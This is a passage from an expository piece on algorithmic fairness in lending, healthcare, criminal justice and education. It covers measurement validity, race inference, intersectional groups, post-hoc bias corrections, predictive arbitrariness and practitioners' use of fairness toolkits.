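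Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend social scientists' methods to developers. They distinguish a construct, the thing one wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. In the healthcare case, the construct was need and the operationalisation was cost.

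Their first test is reliability, meaning whether a measurement stays the same when the construct hasn't changed. In their example, a model based on pupils' test scores rated an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teacher is unlikely to have improved that much.

Developers need several tests to check validity, meaning whether a number measures the right thing. One is whether the number reflects everything relevant and nothing else. The cost of a patient's care fails this test because it also reflects access to care. Developers can also compare the number with related facts that the model didn't use, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' health. Agreement with an existing measure is useful too, unless both have the same flaw. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that predict arrests, but that would be little evidence that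 they measure crime. Developers should also examine what happens when people act on the number.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a toolkit can't reduce it to a pass or a fail. Testing validity also requires evidence from outside the original records. A hospital can get that evidence by ordering blood tests, but nobody has a complete list of crimes. Asking people about their own offending fills only some of the gaps. Where no second measure exists, a developer can still calculate, as Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did, how large the recording error would have to be to overturn a finding.

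### Is a flawed label still better than human judgement?

Defenders of these models can reply that people make biased decisions too. Bao and colleagues quote the argument that what matters is whether a risk tool leads to more unequal outcomes than the status quo or another workable alternative. On this view, if judges would do worse without the tool, a court shouldn't reject it merely because arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

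That is the right comparison, and the healthcare study partly tests it. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 17.2% if the programme had chosen the patients with the highest predicted costs, and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. Doctors' involvement therefore corrected a small part of the bias, and predicting health instead of costs would have corrected much more. But the doctors were working with the flawed scores, so we can't tell from the study whom they would have chosen without them.

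There is less evidence about courts. Bao and colleagues found little conclusive research on how risk tools affect imprisonment, racial disparities or crime in the long term. Judges may also depart from a tool's recommendations, so even an accurate and fair score doesn't guarantee fair decisions. To find out whether a tool is an improvement, a court has to compare what happens to defendants with and without it, and error rates calculated from arrest records can't replace that comparison.

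## What happens when group membership is left out, guessed or drawn too broadly?

Before a toolkit can compare groups, someone has to decide who belongs to each one. An organisation may delete race and sex from its data, believing that this stops a model from discriminating by them. If it never collected that data, it may guess each person's race and sex. Or it may compare men with women and Black applicants with white applicants, but never examine Black women as a separate group.

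### Deleting the attribute

The credit model described earlier, trained without applicants' sex, still produced a gap of 8 percentage points because other columns carried the same information. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a related test on the Adult income data, in which the researchers neutralised the explicit stand-ins for sex and race and corrected every decision that changed as a result. The impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, both still far below 0.8. Education and hours worked, which correlate with sex and race, remained in the data. Someone who considers them fair measures of merit may accept the remaining gap, but can't claim that the model is blind to sex.

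Deletion can also make predictions worse. Imagine a bank that knows only whether applicants are employed or self-employed. In group A, 70% of the self-employed repay and 30% of employees do, while in group B it is the other way round. The bank lends to anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. If it knows the group, it lends to the self-employed in group A and to employees in group B. If it doesn't, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common, everyone appears to have a 50% chance and nobody gets a loan. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that ignoring the attribute can in this way leave both groups and the bank worse off. (Adding a fairness constraint to such a model brings the further risk, described earlier, of lowering both groups' selection rates.)

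Features rarely reverse their meaning so completely, but in medicine they often predict somewhat better for one group than another. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Doctors can use a model's estimate of the risk that the cancer will return to decide how closely to monitor each patient. The team compared a model without race and ethnicity with one that included them, and counted anyone with a predicted risk above 5% as needing close monitoring. The arrows run from the model without race to the model with it:

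| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Share of recurrences missed | 3.1% → 7.9% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| False positive rate | 69.1% → 64.1% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 64.4% → 81.9% |
| Net benefit, as a share of the maximum | 62.7% → 60.4% | 72.5% → 70.9% | 65.2% → 66.2% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

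Without race, the model missed about 3% of recurrences in white patients and 8% to 12% in the other groups. It also overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones for Black patients, and adding race largely fixed this miscalibration. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to inappropriate care for minority patients.

Their figures give mixed support for that conclusion. Adding race widened the largest gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points and slightly lowered the net benefit for Black patients. Roughly 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall in missed cases from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to about one person. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, more than either model.

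A model may need race because other data are less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines this using family history of bowel cancer, comparing a model that ignored race with one that let family history count differently for Black patients. If doctors record family history less completely for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence that no relative had the disease, and only the second model can account for that.

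Removing race works better when developers find something to replace it. Khor and colleagues cite the standard equation for kidney function, which used to include race. Dropping race alone led the equation to underestimate kidney function in Black patients relative to white patients. Researchers then developed equations that use a second blood marker, cystatin C, and don't need race. Another team replaced race in a calculation of the risk of urinary tract infection. In both cases, accuracy within groups did not decline, and doctors could stop treating patients differently by race.

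A developer therefore has to compare the two versions of a model group by group. This requires test data that include race, which many organisations don't have.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, except for mortgages, but they also may not discriminate by race. To check whether they do, regulators and lenders infer it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with how common a surname is in each group and then adjusts for where the person lives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, works through the case of someone called Smith who lives in California in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014):

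| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group that lives in California | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

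The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. Black Americans are less likely than Americans in general to live in California, so the address lowers the chance that this Smith is Black from 22% to 17%. In practice, the regulator uses areas much smaller than a state. The method assumes that, within each racial group, surname and address are unrelated. It also needs a table of surnames by race. Few countries have one, so organisations use the method mostly in the United States (*ℓBISG*, 2026).

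The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose race it knew. Adding up the probabilities gave an estimate of 11,516 Hispanic applicants, compared with an actual total of 11,073. But many users want to assign each person to a group, so they count someone as Hispanic only if the probability is at least 80%. That rule classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, of whom 1,084 were not. It did worse for Black applicants, identifying only 4,630 of 11,871.

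An undercount distorts a comparison of approval rates when the people it misses aren't typical of their group, and usually they aren't. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate the problem with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who knows only the addresses assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. This misplaces all the members of group B who got loans and all the members of group A who didn't, so the gap appears to be 100 points instead of 40.

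The error can also make a gap look smaller. If a second lender ignores neighbourhoods and approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B everywhere, the true gap is again 40 points. But the auditor finds approval rates of 68% in one neighbourhood and 52% in the other, a gap of 16 points, because some people are counted in the wrong group.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues propose counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. For the two lenders this gives:

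| | True gap | Gap if everyone counts in the likeliest group | Gap if everyone counts in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, decides by neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Second lender, decides by race | 40 points | 16 points | 6.4 points |

Proportional counting is exact when people with the same address have the same chance of a loan regardless of race. It understates the gap between the groups when a lender favours people in group A over their neighbours in group B. This is a serious weakness, because that is the discrimination a regulator would most want to find.

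The team then inferred race from census tract alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications in which the applicant's race was known. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a stricter cut-off increased the error. At a cut-off of 90%, the method left out 63% of applicants. Those it identified as Black or Hispanic lived in the most segregated areas, where approval rates for both groups were lower than elsewhere. Proportional counting understated the gaps.

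Errors in inferring race affect lenders as well as applicants. Inferred race was used as evidence for a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer way of inferring race, cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

Guessing people's race from their names can produce more errors for women than for men. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared the self-reported race of voters in six US states with the race inferred from their first names, surnames and addresses. The inference was right for 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Many women take their husband's surname, and if he belongs to another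 group, the surname suggests the wrong group for her. In North Carolina, the method correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race, compared with 50.6% when Dasanaike used their earlier surnames.

These women also differed politically from other women of their group, so the mistakes didn't cancel out. Even with a statistical method meant to correct for uncertain race, the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters was nearly twice its true size. Nobody has repeated this test on loan approvals in the same detail, but a lender that infers race has the same difficulty with married women's surnames, which matters most when it examines women of one race separately.

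### Fair to women, fair to Black applicants, unfair to Black women

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. With 100 applicants of each kind:

| | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 selected | 0 selected | 50% |
| White | 0 selected | 100 selected | 50% |
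| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

A model can show statistical parity when a toolkit tests sex and race separately, yet never select a qualified Black woman. If half the applicants in each combination of race and sex are qualified, the model can also pass equal opportunity on both tests. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this problem when they trained ordinary models on real data.

A correction can create the problem too. AI Fairness 360 includes the method mentioned earlier that switches uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. A model is often most uncertain about people who belong to one favoured group and one disfavoured group, such as white women and Black men. Suppose a developer uses the method to close a gap between men and women:

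| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 15 points |
| After | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30 points |

White women gain what Black men lose, and nothing changes for Black women. A developer who tests only for sex will see that gap disappear but won't notice that the gap by race has doubled.

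Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often mitigating bias for one attribute, such as sex, widens the gap for another, such as race. They tested 11 mitigation methods on five datasets with two protected attributes each, using four kinds of model and three metrics, which gave 120 cases per method. On average, the gap for the other attribute widened in 57.5% of cases.

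That figure sounds worse than it is. If a method had no effect on the other attribute, chance alone would widen the gap slightly in about half the cases. The average share with a large and statistically significant increase, 29.1%, is better evidence of harm, and it varies greatly by method:

| Method | Other gap widened | Large, significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Adding synthetic records to balance the groups (Fair-SMOTE) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
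| Switching uncertain decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Adjusting outputs for equalized odds | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The side effects therefore justify avoiding certain correction methods, but not correction itself. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) likewise reports that several newer methods kept the side effect to 5% or less.

A developer can also correct for both attributes at once by treating each combination as its own group. When Chen, Sarro and colleagues did this, reweighting narrowed the widest gap between the combined groups in 90% of cases, while switching uncertain decisions did so in only 6.7%. Averaged over all the methods, correcting for two attributes lowered accuracy only slightly more than correcting for one (2.4% instead of 2.1%). But the loss in F1-score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

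*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit that tries bias mitigation methods singly and in combination. The researchers tested it on models that predict strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, with groups defined by race and sex together. The corrections usually helped on artificial data, which had biases built in to suit each method. On real patient records, only 22.3% of runs with a single method and 26.2% of runs with several reduced the equalized odds gap. The average gap grew by 0.07 with one method and by 0.16 with several.

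The test was hard because the models were trained on data from states where 9% of the patients were Black, and Souligne and colleagues tested them in states where 28% were and strokes were twice as common. Deployers do face such differences, though. The choice of model mattered more than most corrections did. Two uncorrected models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, but one had an equalized odds gap of 0.360 and the other 0.063.

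### Small groups give unreliable answers

Every further attribute divides the data again. Four yes-or-no attributes make 16 groups, and ten make 1,024. The margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is about:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The college in the earlier examples measured a true positive rate of 70% for group B, based on 200 people who finished the course, so the margin of error is 6 percentage points either way. For a subgroup with 20 finishers, the margin is 20 points.

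Looking for the widest gap between small groups makes sampling error a bigger problem, because it tends to pick out groups whose measured rates are far from their true rates. If 16 groups of 20 people each had a true rate of 70%, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically be about 35 points apart. A developer who corrects this gap is treating noise as discrimination, and may take places from a group that had no advantage.

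The stroke study has this problem because its test data include only 679 Black patients. If half were women and had strokes at the average rate, the true positive rate for Black women would depend on about 50 people and could be off by as much as 14 points. The best of the many combinations of methods tested lowered the gap from 0.063 to 0.014, a change of about 5 points, which is smaller than that possible error. Because it was chosen from so many, part of its success may also be luck.

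An auditor also can't demand equality for every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could always define a group as the people whom a model got wrong, and any imperfect model would then fail. They limit the test to groups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. Their algorithm searches for the group with the worst disparity, adjusts the model and searches again. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, it made false positive rates nearly equal across all such groups, and the resulting models still made useful predictions. In practice, a small organisation is limited by the number of people in its records.

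### Should organisations collect the data?

More data on race, disability or religion would make all these tests more reliable, but people have good reasons to withhold it. Someone could steal the records, or a later manager or government could use them against the people they describe. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's religion also has a harder time discriminating by it. Testing for intersecting groups increases the privacy risk, because a combination of attributes may identify a person even without a name.

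The argument for collecting data on group membership is that an organisation has to measure a disparity before it can correct it. Inferring race doesn't avoid the privacy problem, because the organisation still records a race for each person, without asking them and often wrongly. Researchers know how inaccurate these guesses are only because mortgage lenders and some states record the race people report for themselves.

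As a compromise, US rules let lenders invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and won't affect the decision. This gives better data than guessing, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't. For the arrangement to protect and benefit applicants, the lender must keep the answers from whoever decides on loans, and someone must use the data to look for disparities.

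American lenders now have less legal reason to check whether their practices disadvantage particular groups. According to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the regulator removed "disparate impact", meaning discrimination through a practice's effects rather than its intent, from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. It's unclear whether the courts will accept this. A second rule reduces the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans and gives them until January 2028 to comply, according to the firm's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

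## What can an organisation fix by adjusting the outputs of a model it bought?

An organisation with reliable data on group membership may still be unable to retrain a model it bought from a vendor. The vendor chose the training data, the features and the outcome to predict, and under the contract the buyer usually cannot change any of them. The buyer receives a score for each person and can change only how it turns those scores into decisions.

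### Separate cut-offs, and sometimes a coin toss

The method of Hardt and colleagues, introduced earlier, suits this position because it leaves the model alone. The deployer needs past records of each person's score, group and outcome. From these it calculates the true and false positive rates that each possible cut-off would produce in each group. Suppose the college has bought a model that predicts less accurately for group B:

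| Group and cut-off score | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 70 | 40% | 5% |
| Group A, 55 | 80% | 25% |
| Group A, 40 | 90% | 45% |
| Group B, 50 | 65% | 25% |

To meet equal opportunity, the college can keep group B's cut-off at 50 and set group A's at the score, between 55 and 70, that also gives a true positive rate of 65%. Group A's false positive rate would then be below 25%, so the model would still fail equalized odds.

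Equalized odds requires rates of 65% and 25% in group A, and no single cut-off produces both. The college can achieve them by combining two cut-offs. It admits everyone in group A who scores above 70, rejects everyone below 40 and tosses a coin for each person in between. Each rate is then halfway between its values at the two cut-offs, which gives exactly 65% and 25%.

With a cut-off of 55, the college would have admitted 400 of the 500 people in group A who would finish, but with the coin it admits 325. Either way it admits 125 who would not finish, and nobody in group B gains, so this is levelling down. Hardt and colleagues showed that the group with the worst predictions always sets the limit. They see an advantage in this, because poor predictions now hurt the decision-maker, which gives it a reason to collect better data. But a college that bought its model can't improve it, and can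 only complain to the vendor or find another.

As *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out, the coin also ignores the scores of applicants between the two cut-offs, however accurate those scores are. A group A applicant who scores 69 has the same chance of getting in as one who scores 41. In group B, an applicant who scores 69 would certainly get in and one who scores 41 certainly wouldn't.

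If the vendor supplies only yes-or-no predictions, the deployer can't adjust cut-offs. It can still reverse some predictions at random, with a different probability for each group, as Pleiss and colleagues describe.

### Changing only the uncertain decisions

Reject-option correction, the method behind the earlier example of switching uncertain decisions, follows a fixed rule rather than changing decisions at random. The user defines a band around the cut-off, such as predicted probabilities between 40% and 60%. Inside the band, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone from the other group gets the unfavourable one. Decisions outside the band don't change.

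With the correction, an applicant from the disadvantaged group with a 41% chance of finishing gets a place, while one from the other group with a 59% chance doesn't. The correction does little for a group with few members in the range of scores it changes, and it depends on someone correctly identifying the disadvantaged group.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

At a publicly funded college in Ontario, an early warning system predicts which new students are unlikely to finish, so that advisers can contact them. The college's commercial platform selected the algorithm automatically, and staff couldn't change that choice. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked what such a college could achieve by correcting the predictions.

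The researchers couldn't run corrections on the college's own system, so they trained a replica on its records and treated the replica as closed. The data covered 168,550 students in their first semester, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international. The results come from 42,138 records that the researchers held back for testing.

In this study, a "positive" is a prediction that the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a student whom nobody contacts and who later withdraws, fails or transfers elsewhere. A false negative is a student who takes up an adviser's time but would have succeeded anyway.

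The table shows the false positive rate, which here is the share of struggling students the system would miss. Each correction handled only one attribute, so the figures for gender, age and residency come from separate runs.

| | Women | Men | Under 25 | 25 to 35 | Over 35 | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 41% | 43% | 62% | 67% | 44% | 56% |
| One new cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 61% | 45% | 49% | 67% | 71% | 50% | 56% |
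| Readjusting scores within each group (decoupled classifiers) | 56% | 41% | 43% | 62% | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | 50% | 34% | 36% | 56% | 63% | 38% | 58% |
| Reversing predictions with high "bias scores" (MBS) | 84% | 73% | 43% | 62% | 67% | 44% | 55% |
| Replacing suspect predictions in one group (bias mitigation) | 56% | 41% | 43% | 62% | 67% | 44% | 77% |
| Predicting success for half of each group (GBCP) | 12% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 9% |

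Some corrections had little effect. Readjusting scores within each group changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. With the reject option, the model identified more of the struggling men and women, but the gap between the two groups stayed at about 15 points, and the gap between the youngest and oldest students widened.

MBS is the clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the metrics improve while students are no better off. The gap in true positive rates between women and men shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gaps in false positive rates and predicted success also narrowed. But MBS did this by predicting success for 96% of women and 91% of men. Based on the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed were for struggling students, who would no longer hear from an adviser.

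GBCP missed far fewer struggling students and nearly equalised the rates for women and men, but it marked about half of all students as at risk, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. McConvey and colleagues estimate that the college's advisers could handle between 8% and 25% of students, so they judge the method unusable. However, they chose the target of half themselves. With a target of 80% predicted success, the same method would mark about a fifth of each group, which the advisers could manage. The study therefore shows only that equal selection rates were unworkable with a target of half.

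The test data included only 42 students whose gender the college recorded as neither male nor female or didn't record. The uncorrected system identified 67% of those in this group who would succeed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. None of the corrections could achieve much with so few students.

### When the smallest group isn't the disadvantaged one

Before correction, the system predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. Two of the six implementations widened this gap. Both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, and for residency that group was international students.

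The reject option raised the international students' rate slightly and lowered the domestic rate to 71%. Bias mitigation raised the international rate to 96% and changed no domestic predictions. McConvey and colleagues repeated the bias mitigation with 20 random starting points, and every time all 706 changes were to international students' predictions.

These students already had a higher rate of predicted success. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 changes would take an adviser's help away from struggling students. Both methods treat the positive prediction as a benefit, which makes sense for a loan but not for a system that decides who gets support.

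The researchers reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The reject option now cut the gap from 16 points to about 9. The share of struggling students the system missed rose from 44% to 50% among domestic students and fell from 56% to 46% among international students. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the adapted code could make corrections only for a minority.

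The rule about group size came from the researchers' own implementations. AI Fairness 360 makes the user specify the privileged group, so a user could make this mistake only deliberately or through ignorance. The result is good evidence that an unexamined default can reverse a correction, but weak evidence against the published methods. McConvey and colleagues also simplified or adapted several of the other methods, and they didn't test Hardt and colleagues' method.

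The study also covers only one college, and nobody can check whether the replica makes the same predictions as the system the college bought, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The records count a transfer to another institution as failure and don't show which students had already received help. An organisation that buys a model would face the same problems with the label and usually couldn't choose a better one.

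### The same fairness score, but different people

A deployer that compares corrections only by fairness and accuracy can't see whose decisions each one changes. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained corrected models on five datasets and tuned them to reach similar fairness and accuracy. They listed the people whose decisions each correction had changed. Fewer than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them, and in one comparison on credit data the share was below 2%.

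These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. On the credit data, the reject option changed 0.4% of decisions and constrained training changed 18%, so the lists of people whose decisions they changed could overlap by only about 2% at most. But that difference also matters, because a deployer choosing between two models with similar scores may not realise that one changes more than 40 times as many decisions. Corrected models can also differ in how often they give the favourable decision. On the Adult data, one gave it to about 17% of people and another to about 9%.

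Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. The first figure in each cell is the average share of decisions that changed, and the second is the share that changed in all ten runs:

| Dataset | Reject option | Separate cut-offs | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.2%, 11.2% | 8.6%, 8.5% | 18.9%, 0.06% |
| COMPAS | 13.6%, 13.6% | 16.0%, 13.5% | 31.1%, 29.7% |
| Credit | 0.4%, 0.4% | 1.0%, 0.6% | 18.4%, 0.03% |

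Output correction is consistent as long as the purchased model stays the same. The reject option always changes the same decisions, and separate cut-offs nearly always do. Constrained training is itself randomised, and on two of these datasets chance almost entirely determined which people it affected.

Corrected predictions may not stay stable when the vendor updates the model. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On a task predicting students' performance, the ten models mostly agreed. After a fairness correction, predictions were consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin toss. On Brazilian exam data, corrections cut the average gap in error rates from 28 points to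 4 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%, so the usual metrics did not reveal the inconsistency.

Their explanation is that a fairness limit can create a choice where there was none. For example, the most accurate cut-off may break the limit, while a stricter one and a more lenient one both meet it and are as accurate as each other. Anyone whose score lies between those two is then accepted or rejected depending on which one the developer happens to pick.

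Part of the increase that Long and colleagues found may come from how they measured disagreement. They used the spread of scores, and corrected models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so the spread is large when they disagree. Two ordinary models that score someone at 0.49 and 0.51 also reach opposite decisions, but the spread between their scores is tiny.

Models can be arbitrary even without any correction. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on different samples of the COMPAS data. For about half the defendants, two randomly chosen models agreed less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, they agreed about half the time, which is the lowest agreement possible. Mitigation can add to this arbitrariness, but a deployer should measure how much was already there before blaming the correction.

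### Is an arbitrary decision unfair?

If someone loses a place because of a random seed, nothing in their record explains why they were rejected and a similar applicant wasn't, so they have nothing to dispute or improve. The group's rates are no comfort either, since those rates would have been the same if someone else had lost the place.

Borderline cases have to go one way or the other, and an open lottery in which each borderline applicant has a known chance can reasonably be defended as a fair way to share out scarce places. A model whose seed the vendor picked once is harder to defend this way. The same person then loses every time they apply, and if many employers buy that model, they lose at all of them. They also never learn that chance played a part.

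The number of people this affects varies widely. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied data from a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off.

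Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their models before any fairness correction, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Long and colleagues instead average the models' scores. Averaging 17 models on one dataset and 30 on another reduced disagreement to its level before the fairness correction, and the results stayed fair. Cooper and colleagues have the software give no decision when its models disagree, but the simplest version would have left almost half of the COMPAS cases undecided.

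All of these remedies require many versions of the model, and a buyer usually has only one. If the Catalan pattern holds elsewhere, the buyer can treat a score near the cut-off as a rough sign that the decision is arbitrary and pass the case to a member of staff. The person affected then has someone to question, although two members of staff may also decide the same case differently.

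## How do practitioners use and misuse the toolkits?

Before running a toolkit, the user has to choose the data, the protected attribute and the metric, so the harms described so far depend partly on what that person knows and how much time they have. Researchers began studying these users soon after the first toolkits came out. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners, people who build or check models for a living.

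### Use has grown faster than expertise

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, covering privacy, transparency and safety as well as fairness. In studies from before 2022, few practitioners knew of toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and some first heard of them from the researcher interviewing them. Since 2023, researchers have met many practitioners who already use the toolkits to audit products and who adapt the toolkits to their own work. Some companies now have a regular procedure for fairness testing, which used to depend on individuals who cared about it.

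The trend is probably real, but nobody has measured its size. The review mostly compares different people interviewed in different years, and people who agree to talk about fairness are more likely than their colleagues to work on it. In one of the few repeat studies, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. The practitioners had noticed a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes more than about software.

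Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. Most of the findings below therefore come from what practitioners, largely in Western countries, told researchers about their work.

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when responsible AI is their job. That is a count of papers on many topics, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of toolkit users are unqualified. But Deng and colleagues also point to four studies specifically about fairness tools:

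- Lee and Singh (2021) examined six open-source toolkits and asked practitioners what they needed from them.
- Richardson and colleagues, in *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario.
- Deng led an earlier study, in 2022, in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked with a toolkit.
- Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi (2025), in *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning*, gave a take-home task and exercises to 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias, then interviewed them.

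In all four, people who wanted to use the tools often didn't understand how the impact ratio differs from equal opportunity, or how a correction during training differs from one made afterwards. Participants in the study by Cinca and colleagues found biases in two datasets with the help of mitigation methods, but had more trouble deciding which metric suited the situation, and sometimes relied on their own views instead. They couldn't remove all the bias, which they attributed to models reducing a complex process to a few variables.

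### What changes when someone gets a toolkit

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, compared what people do with and without a toolkit. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. Each participant talked through how they would help an imaginary hospital cut costs by predicting which patients would return within 30 days. The ten with no practical experience of fairness did this without a toolkit, then took a tutorial on one and worked on a similar task, predicting how heavily patients would use medical services.

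Thinking about fairness didn't come naturally to these ten participants in the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed how the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed the metrics against one another and against accuracy, and considered corrections. The experienced users valued the toolkits mainly because they saved time and gave them something to show colleagues who can't code.

Yet 12 of the 30 participants ran every metric the toolkit offered without asking what each one meant or whether it suited the task. They called the model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. These 12 included six of the ten beginners, four of the nine participants with some experience of fairness, and two of the 11 with the most.

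The gain in awareness isn't all due to the software. By the second task, the beginners had already answered an interviewer's questions about possible harms, and some said the conversation had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. No comparison group did both tasks without the tutorial, so the study can't separate the two influences.

The interviews suggest that people learn to choose metrics by talking to others. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without considering what each one meant. Four people had taken machine learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, and none mentioned any harms during the interview. By contrast, three people with long experience in machine learning but none in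 fairness compared the model's results across groups without being prompted.

### Five mistakes that look like diligence

The simplest mistake is to delete the sensitive column. In the 2022 study, participants who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to prevent bias by removing or ignoring it before training. But other columns usually contain much of the same information, as the earlier examples from lending and income prediction show. Deletion also makes the toolkit useless unless the user keeps a separate copy of the column, because comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

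Users also change the problem to suit the software. Balayn and colleagues note that practitioners in earlier interview studies often did this inappropriately. Suppose a college wants to predict applicants' final marks, but its toolkit is built for yes-or-no outcomes. An analyst might convert the marks into pass or fail at 50%, and the fairness results would then depend on that threshold. A group whose members mostly score between 50% and 55% would look as successful as one whose members score 80%. In the Adult data, as described earlier, moving the income threshold changed how much a correction reduced accuracy.

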